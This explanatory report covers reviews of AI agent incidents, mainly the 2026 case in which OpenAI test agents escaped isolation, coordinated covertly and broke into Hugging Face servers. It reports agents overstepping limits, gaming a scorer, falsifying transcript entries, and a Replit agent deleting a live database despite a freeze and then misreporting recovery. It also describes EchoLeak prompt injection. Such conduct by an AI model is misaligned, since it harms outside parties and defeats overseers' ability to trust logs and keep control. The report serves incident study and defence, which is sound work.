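Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some firms to let agents respond first when their systems fail, with the power to make repairs. He predicts that agents will fix many problems but will one day encounter a fault they can't handle, try several repairs and make it worse before any person gets involved. People will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still attempting repairs. Hochstein says he has no idea how people will respond afterwards to the agents' part in the incident. Reviewers would have to separate the original fault from the attempted repairs,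 which they could do only if the system had recorded what each agent changed and when.

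## Case report: the reviews of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. About six weeks later, OpenAI and investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published separate long reviews on the same day. The reviews describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they explain much less about why people at OpenAI let the tests continue after seeing earlier warnings.

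### What the agents did

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests internally before it releases a model, to decide which safeguards the model needs. It turns some safeguards off so that the scores reflect the model's full ability. The incident happened during internal testing, not in a product, and OpenAI says it didn't affect customers' data.

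OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access. But agents found flaws in a shared service that supplied their software packages. They used the service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some other internal data.

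*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had fewer safeguards in the tests.

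Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Part of that gap may exist because an agent stuck on a hard task works longer and so has more chances to find the board.

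Agents on the board soon worked out the secret codes that the test required as answers. However, their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained in the wrong way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how a code was obtained. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

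### The warnings before the breach

People and monitoring systems at OpenAI noticed parts of this behaviour several times before anyone connected them.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response remained unaware of the board |
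| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | The security team took the service offline, closed the known route, rebuilt the service and told its developer |
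| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The events up to 5 July were already incidents, because agents had broken boundaries OpenAI had set, but for outsiders most were near misses. One exception came on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run used credentials left exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence of a connection to the July attack.

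The security team acted quickly on 5 July and preserved the old service's storage as evidence. But it closed one route without addressing the agents' tendency to look for others. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet again by a different method. Wu's narrow repairs to a personal assistant also lasted only days.

OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet an internal team had seen activity on such a board in late May, and according to OpenAI's account of 27 June, responders linked the alert to a test that was using the package service as a message board. If that account describes what they understood that day, different people at OpenAI had most of the necessary information but didn't combine it.

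A one-hour debrief on 6 July, with someone from each of these groups, might have done so. It could have shown that agents had been seeking contact and internet access for at least six weeks, which was a good reason not to restart the tests the next day. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the new software flaws, so the debrief couldn't have revealed those.

The decision on 27 June looks worse now than it may have then. The agents were taking a hacking test, so an alert about network scanning could have seemed normal. To judge the advice fairly, reviewers would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had received and how many had been harmless. The lack of visible outside harm over the next week may also have been falsely reassuring, as near misses were in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

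Some of the warnings came during training, which made delay more harmful because training can strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI trained the research model while agents had access to the improvised board and the internet. When it later examined one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. The model was probably becoming more likely to repeat the near misses that OpenAI was slow to learn from.

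OpenAI was also lucky in how it found out. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days earlier. If the agents had then left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

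Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring helps when nobody sees a sign, but on 27 June a monitor worked and people investigated, and the run still continued.

Some employees may also have raised the general problem much earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives with concerns about poor monitoring of new models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The report relies on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed workers. If it is accurate, these employees felt able to speak up, and greater psychological safety alone wouldn't have changed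 the result.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

OpenAI agreed terms with the outside investigators on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

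They had seven questions to answer:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did this change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely follow a list that METR had already published for investigations of this kind.

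The main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack developed but not how many agents stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had come into contact with the board, including some the investigators already had.

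With the larger set, the reviewers could estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. The first set could have misled them, and a team investigating a smaller failure can easily be misled in the same way if it searches its logs only for runs that contain the error.

The investigators also checked how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts were missing short stretches, so the records covered only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Even if every sampled message had matched a transcript, up to about 3% of the rest might not. Still, any team with a large log could repeat this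 check in an afternoon.

### What they could not examine

The agreement excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, included staff's decisions to let the run continue and to restart the tests. But all seven questions were about the models and the test, so the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff made them.

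OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. They were free to describe the terms of the arrangement, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

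The investigators also couldn't run the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after an attack on another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations. For example, they couldn't tell the same agents that the scorer ignored their methods and see whether an attack still developed. The investigators' account of the agents' motives therefore depends mostly on what the agents wrote.

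The investigators found, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7% of the total), entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one false entry that the investigators knew about, and skilful falsification would be the hardest kind to find.

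This weakens the comparison between a transcript and the Army's recorded hits, because the soldiers couldn't alter the hit record. A team whose agents can affect their own transcripts should keep a second record on a system the agents can't reach. Hugging Face had such a record. On 20 July, the two companies found the same stolen credentials and outside account in their separate investigations, which strongly suggested a single incident.

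### AI analysts and their errors

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. The investigators describe most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 years of full-time work for all of them.

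The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The analysts made serious errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

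A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but its summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to check the episode, it suggested that the earlier one had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

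The last error is the most worrying for anyone planning a review. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the summaries may make the agents look more honest or impressive than they were. The researchers saw no specific case of an analyst lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. But the work would have taken that person 65 years, and the investigators say a similar inquiry without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Better instructions improved the results somewhat.

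A team with one failed run is in a much better position, because people can read the important parts themselves. If it uses an AI analyst, it should ask for the exact passage behind each claim and preferably use a different model from the one that failed. It can also plant a few known events in the material and count how many the analyst finds.

### What OpenAI concluded and changed

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour. The agents looked for ways to score well without doing the task as intended, persisted when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's main security lesson was that several independent barriers should protect the same boundary, because no single barrier is enough.

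Some of the resulting changes count as strong under the hospital ranking. OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and says technical controls now stop its riskiest tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. It is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which would address the problem that led many agents to start searching. This training is harder to place in the ranking because a model may not apply it in a new situation.

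OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. On 27 June, on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now a system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule would have stopped the June run only if someone had classed that alert as severe. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary or bypass another company's security. It also plans to specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. Clear authority to refuse a restart might have mattered most on 7 July. But in August, OpenAI described much of this as unfinished.

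Before the incident, OpenAI had AI systems that monitored models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This may well be true, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but the claim comes from OpenAI's own test on an incident it already understood. Before searching old runs for similar behaviour, OpenAI had tuned its monitors using the investigation's findings, so good results on the same events are weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with the claim, and staff who receive many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously. An earlier alert would also have helped only if people had acted on it, which they had not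 done in June.

OpenAI also reports that, in a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use "could" make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This suggests that the risk to customers is much smaller than it was in the tests, but "could" makes the figure a best case, and OpenAI called related experiments preliminary.

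### Where the two reviews differ

The reviews mostly agree on the sequence of events, but they emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report mainly describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were more interested in learning how to trick the scorer, and many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI's summary of the same day is closer to Wijk and colleagues' view.

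The difference affects what a team should fix. If agents are stealing answers, hiding the answers better should help. If they are trying to satisfy a check that doesn't exist, hiding the answers may only make them search harder. Removing impossible tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to stop would be better in that case.

The reviews also differ on the agents' falsifications. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors use, while the outside investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but the investigators could not resolve this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Other companies should not assume from OpenAI's statement that their own transcripts are safe.

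The reviews also give different impressions of how often agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that declined, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The investigators' figures suggest that fewer than 54 of the 533 agents already on the board stayed out of the attack at that stage. Accurate quotations can still mislead readers about what was typical, so a review should report how common a behaviour was alongside its examples.

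### Whether either review was a debrief

The definition in the 2013 meta-analysis requires four elements.

| Element | OpenAI's review | METR and Redwood's review |
|---|---|---|
| Active self-learning | Unclear, because OpenAI does not describe what the staff who handled the warnings concluded for themselves | Absent, because outsiders drew the conclusions |
| Developmental intent | Largely present, although lawyers were involved and OpenAI also had its reputation to protect | Present, since the investigators wanted to understand the agents and had no role in judging staff |
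| Specific events | Present | Present, with a focus on 7 to 13 July |
| Multiple information sources | Present: logs, transcripts, Hugging Face and outside security experts | Present: messages, transcripts and conversations with researchers |

Neither review is clearly a debrief. OpenAI's resembles a software postmortem, and the other is closer to an accident investigation with a narrow scope. OpenAI may have held debriefs in private, and it would have had good reasons not to publish what individual employees said in them.

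The weakness in self-learning still matters because the least explained events are human decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from its models and none from its employees. The complaint about the models applies only to the technical report, since OpenAI's summary quotes many chains of thought. The lack of employees' reasoning is more serious for anyone who wants to learn from the response.

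A facilitator using advocacy and inquiry could have told the on-call staff, "You linked the alert to a test, and the run continued. That worries me, because the agents were using a service in a way nobody intended. How did it look to you?" The staff might have answered that such alerts came every day, that nobody knew who could stop a run, or that stopping one would have delayed a release. Each answer would require a different fix, and the published reviews don't show which was true.

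### The dispute over independent access

Demands for openness began within days of OpenAI's announcement. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack so that others in the industry could study them. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, but gave no date.

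The outside review was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37. The agreed period for the outside review began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The start date is wrong, but the criticism is fair in practice.

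OpenAI chose the questions, supplied the records and could remove passages from the report, which gave it a lot of influence over what the public learned, even if the investigators were honest. It also kept its own conduct outside the scope of their review, so people who wanted to know whether it had handled the warnings responsibly had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account and on leaks to newspapers.

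Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions while writing, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

They also point out that OpenAI gave them more than it had first agreed to. It invited them back twice, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let their AI analysts process much more data. They think this sets a strong precedent for similar independent investigations.

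The investigators argue convincingly that their work was valuable. Despite the restrictions, they published unwelcome findings, such as how readily the agents joined the attack and how many transcripts contained false entries. OpenAI alone might not have published either figure. But readers can't tell which passages the investigators softened to protect future access. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to do so.

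Even without a law, companies could reduce the problem by agreeing on the scope of an outside inquiry before an incident, when nobody knows which questions will be embarrassing. The scope should include the decisions of staff and managers. A company can reasonably withhold details of how it trained a model to protect trade secrets, but that is a poor reason not to explain why a test resumed on a particular day.

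### The review that OpenAI has not published

On 26 August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had detected and responded to the early signs. Its technical report says some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day uses the stronger "should have". Neither document explains who made the relevant decisions or what they knew.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it updated until September, that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and only later as a problem with the models' behaviour. This initial view may help explain why the July response concentrated on closing a technical route. In late September, the company was still searching for other harmful activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies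 Dozens* (2026).

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a further document from 18 November, in which OpenAI said it now monitors its models in most uses, including all internal uses that involve tools. As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a separate review of its response process. Such a review would need to establish what the internal team did with its observations in late May, what the on-call staff understood on 27 June, and who approved the restart on 7 July.

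## Other agent incidents, and how they are recorded and classified

Outsiders know far more about the July 2026 breach than about most other agent failures. The public record of an incident is often a few posts, some leaked documents or a news story, and its contents depend a lot on who noticed the failure first.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the agent reportedly deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions to make no changes. The agent issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one.

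The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, posted screenshots of the conversation on X, so the public evidence was mostly his messages and the agent's replies. The agent had told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, and it worked. He might have abandoned recoverable data if he had trusted the agent's account.

Lemkin's complaints were largely about the agent, which had ignored his instructions and then given him false information. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, but his reply was mainly about the platform. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both changes count as strong under the hospital ranking because they don't rely on the agent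 obeying instructions. The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so it could work only if the agent obeyed it.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in a single week of March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" tied to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools. It said that an engineer in that case had acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that AI-written code was not the root cause.

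Both accounts could be accurate if they counted different things. If an engineer asks an AI tool one question, then writes the code by hand and introduces a fault, the change is arguably "AI-assisted" even if the tool had nothing to do with the fault. Judging the trend also requires knowing how often changes made without AI cause outages, and neither account includes that figure. If engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of outages caused by a change will involve AI even if it adds no risk.

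Amazon's explanation includes a person, an agent and a document. The Wharton article attributes the failure mainly to the agent and describes its bad advice as a fundamental limitation of language models. That seems too quick, because a new employee who had read only the outdated page could easily have given the same advice. Grigorev's database was also lost because of an old file that nobody had removed.

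Amazon responded by having senior engineers review AI-assisted changes. In the hospital ranking this is a double check, which counts as weak, and a senior engineer will catch the next mistake of this kind only if they happen to know that the page is out of date. The Wharton article also recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources, which is closer to addressing the cause, though deleting old pages would be better still.

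### The wiki incident

Outsiders were the first to document what OpenAI's agents did on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, and no outage had drawn attention to it. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were taking a test of web research and supposedly had controlled access to the web. They worked out that they could edit public wikis, and for weeks they used them to exchange thousands of messages about the test.

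SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Over two months, that is about 280 posts a day. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Like Hugging Face's server records, this history was evidence that OpenAI didn't control, and without it the researchers would have had much less to publish.

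OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the edits had gone "undetected until late August", while Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) said in its headline that the takeover "stayed secret for weeks". A reviewer would need to know whether OpenAI's staff had noticed the edits, because the company needs better monitoring if they hadn't, and a rule about disclosure if they had and told nobody outside.

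Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more sites. By 9 September the total had grown by twelve, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers believed that the agents on these sites were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to use the web and didn't need to escape from anything. An alarm designed to detect escapes would therefore have missed them. Whoever gave the agents web access may have thought it only let them read pages, but it also let them change any site that visitors can edit.

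### OpenAI's search of its logs

The July breach prompted OpenAI to search its agents' old logs for similar behaviour. *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a late-September Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites one person briefed on the search who estimated that it had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the work to take months. It had already notified dozens of outside organisations.

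On 25 September OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the links were not publicly listed and that the images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI removes names and other identifying details from such data before using it, but it declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people.

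Finding an incident late also makes it harder to tell the people affected. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it by emailing a general government inbox on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that this was unacceptable. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It rated two of them "critical", although it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

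By then OpenAI had new reporting rules, which it published on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. It promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, added that it was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. But two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it was locked down and shaped by company lawyers. A company that has to notify dozens of organisations needs lawyers, but engineers can't learn much from incidents they aren't allowed to read about, so somebody should prepare an account of them that the teams running agents can see.

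Reuters reported that the Hugging Face breach prompted three other developers, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to look for similar behaviour by their agents, and that all three found it. According to Gravestein, who writes a newsletter about AI, Anthropic reported up to three incidents on 30 July, and on 6 August Meta reported one that happened while it was testing an unreleased model. These counts can't be used to rank the companies, because they also depend on how thoroughly each one searched.

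### Reviews that start with an alarm and reviews that start with a search

The damage at Replit and Amazon alerted people within hours, so they could save the logs and ask those involved what they had been thinking. But relying on damage to reveal incidents can miss those that cause no obvious disruption, such as an agent quietly posting a user's photograph to an unlisted page.

People searching old logs can find these quiet events and see that several are related. OpenAI now places the July breach in a wider pattern of models using forbidden strategies on difficult tasks. But searchers mostly find what they know to look for. Someone who searched only for agents escaping a closed environment would have missed the wiki incident, because the agents involved had web access. The people who approved a run in May may also have forgotten why they did.

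Reading a random sample avoids the first of these problems but often misses rare events. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all runs contain a problem they would recognise. A company with a million runs could still have nearly 10,000 that contain such a problem. A team needs targeted searches to find incidents, and occasional random samples to discover kinds of failure nobody thought to search for.

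A search also works only if the logs still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Under a 30-day rule, the records of an agent's actions in June would have been deleted by August, when OpenAI discovered the break-in at the Australian portal.

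A team that discovers an incident months later can still hold a useful debrief about the period when nobody noticed, even though it can hardly debrief the agent's run as a recent event. The team would ask who could have seen the activity, what they did see, and why it looked normal.

### What public databases record

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the July breach with a dated timeline and 12 linked reports from journalists, companies and researchers. The entry is useful for learning what happened on which day, but it doesn't contain enough information to work out why on-call staff let a test continue.

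Automatic classification can make incident records less accurate. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and label news stories. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines the wiki takeover with the Hugging Face attack and attributes both to agents that had "escaped containment", although the wiki agents apparently had permission to be on the web. It also classes the wiki as critical online infrastructure, although the site had only 20 edits in ten years. A team that took its lessons from this entry would strengthen its agents' containment but leave their web permissions unchanged.

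### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a link and a supporting word-for-word quotation, which shows that somebody made the claim but not that every detail is true.

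The registry separates harm that happened, such as the Replit deletion, from harm that someone showed to be possible, such as EchoLeak. In EchoLeak, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry also records whether the agent itself acted or a person acted on its output. By Amazon's account of its outage, the engineer acted, so the case would belong with the 36 records in which a person acted on an agent's output.

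In 336 of the 487 records, the system was based on generative AI and the agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as a one-in-four chance that an agent failure hurts somebody. The table shows why, using the counts in their appendix.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the real world | 56 | 44 |
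| A safety failure, with no attacker involved | 38 | 34 |
| A flaw that someone reported to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Researchers' reports and demonstrations make up 72% of these records and almost never involve harm, because their purpose is to find flaws before they hurt anyone. In the other two rows, 83% of the records involve harm. The 24% figure combines both groups, so it depends on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many reports and demonstrations, with the same share involving harm, the figure would have been about 15% without any agent being safer. One independent researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm, and leaving it out raises the figure to 31%.

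Comparisons within the registry have the same weakness. Harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about agents that ask for approval. This difference doesn't show that approval steps prevent harm, because 23 of the 25 records about agents that ask for approval are researchers' reports and demonstrations. The other two are a real attack and a safety failure. Both caused harm, but two cases are too few to show whether approval works.

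The registry also contains almost no near misses. Of its 487 records, 92 are safety failures with no attacker, and all but five of those caused harm. (This count includes physical systems such as robots, so it is larger than the 38 in the table.) Failures of this kind surely end harmlessly more often than that, but companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked. For the same reason, the registry can't show which safeguards are effective, and in 390 of the 487 cases its sources don't describe how any controls performed.

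The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, so nobody knows how often two people would independently classify an event the same way. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

The registry is more useful for checking what a team's tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads. An agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a live database during a code freeze, as Replit's did with no attacker present. A team could pick a few of the 92 safety failures that resemble its own work, recreate them in a safe copy of its system and run its agent on each one many times.

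### Classifying the causes

A registry entry describes what happened and, at best, how. To investigate why, a team can use the three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues proposed. System factors include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are grouped by the stage of the agent's work at which they occur. The agent can miss an input, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out the choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these last labels for visible faults in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

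The table applies the framework to the Replit deletion. The causes are hypotheses, except that the agent evidently could change the live database.

| Type of factor | Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | No software enforced the freeze | The scaffolding code, with a log of changes to it |
| System: system prompt | Standing instructions pushed the agent to fix errors on its own | The system prompt in use that day |
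| Contextual: tools | The agent could change the live database | Its permissions, and the state of the database before and after |
| Contextual: task | The freeze conflicted with an earlier request | The customer's messages, in order |
| Cognitive: observation | The instruction to freeze was no longer in the text the model received | The model's complete input at that step |
| Cognitive: decision-making | The model received the instruction but gave priority to something else | The chain of thought and the commands that followed |

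The last two rows would look identical to the customer, since the agent ignores an instruction in both, but they need different repairs. Repeating the instruction before every command would help if the model had lost it, but would probably do little if the model still had it and overrode it. Removing the agent's access to the live database works in either case, so Replit could sensibly do this before anyone knew which failure had occurred.

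Ezell and colleagues ran into this problem when they classified EchoLeak from public information. They could tell that Copilot's software had failed to filter out a malicious email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

They call for more records, in two tiers. An incident report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as the random seed, the tools involved and what they allowed, and a redacted log. Developers and deployers should keep more detailed records for investigators who ask, including complete, timestamped inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, a log of changes to each version, any errors the tools returned, and the state of each tool before, during and after the run. Developers and deployers should also be ready to give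 investigators secure access to the same model version so they can rerun the incident.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping these records for a default period similar to Anthropic's 30 days, and longer when an investigation needs it or when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. The searches of 2026 suggest that 30 days is too short for agents that can change anything outside their own test environment. Longer storage costs money and puts users' privacy at greater risk, so a company could delete the content of ordinary conversations on schedule and keep the list of commands and outside connections for a year. That list alone would reveal an agent that posted to a wiki 280 times a day.

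The framework's biggest gap is the lack of a group for the people involved. It borrows from a system for classifying aviation accidents that has separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation's influence, but its own three groups describe the agent and its surroundings. Amazon's outdated wiki page is clearly a contextual factor, and the agent's bad inference is a failure of understanding. The engineer who trusted the advice doesn't clearly fit any group, and neither does a manager who had told everyone to work faster. A team that uses the framework should add a group for the people who set the task, approved the steps and acted on the results, or its reviewers will keep concluding that the agent was to blame.

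## Experiments on agents' logs, explanations and self-review

A team with a complete transcript still has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps caused the failure. In experiments, current language models find that step in about half of short runs and a third of long ones. Agents often claim to have finished work they skipped, so reviewers can't simply believe an agent's own account. Reviewing their own failures helps agents do better mainly when something outside the model shows what went wrong.

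### Finding the step in the transcript

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step at which a run went wrong. The agent matters because many systems divide a task among several agents, such as one that plans and another that browses the web. The best-known test is the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each run where a correction would have made the run succeed, and a model has to identify the same step.

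Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on this benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table compares their results with the benchmark's original 2025 scores, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report them in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

| Model | Correct step, short runs (9 steps on average) | Correct step, long runs (29 steps on average) |
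|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 result | 26% | 9% |
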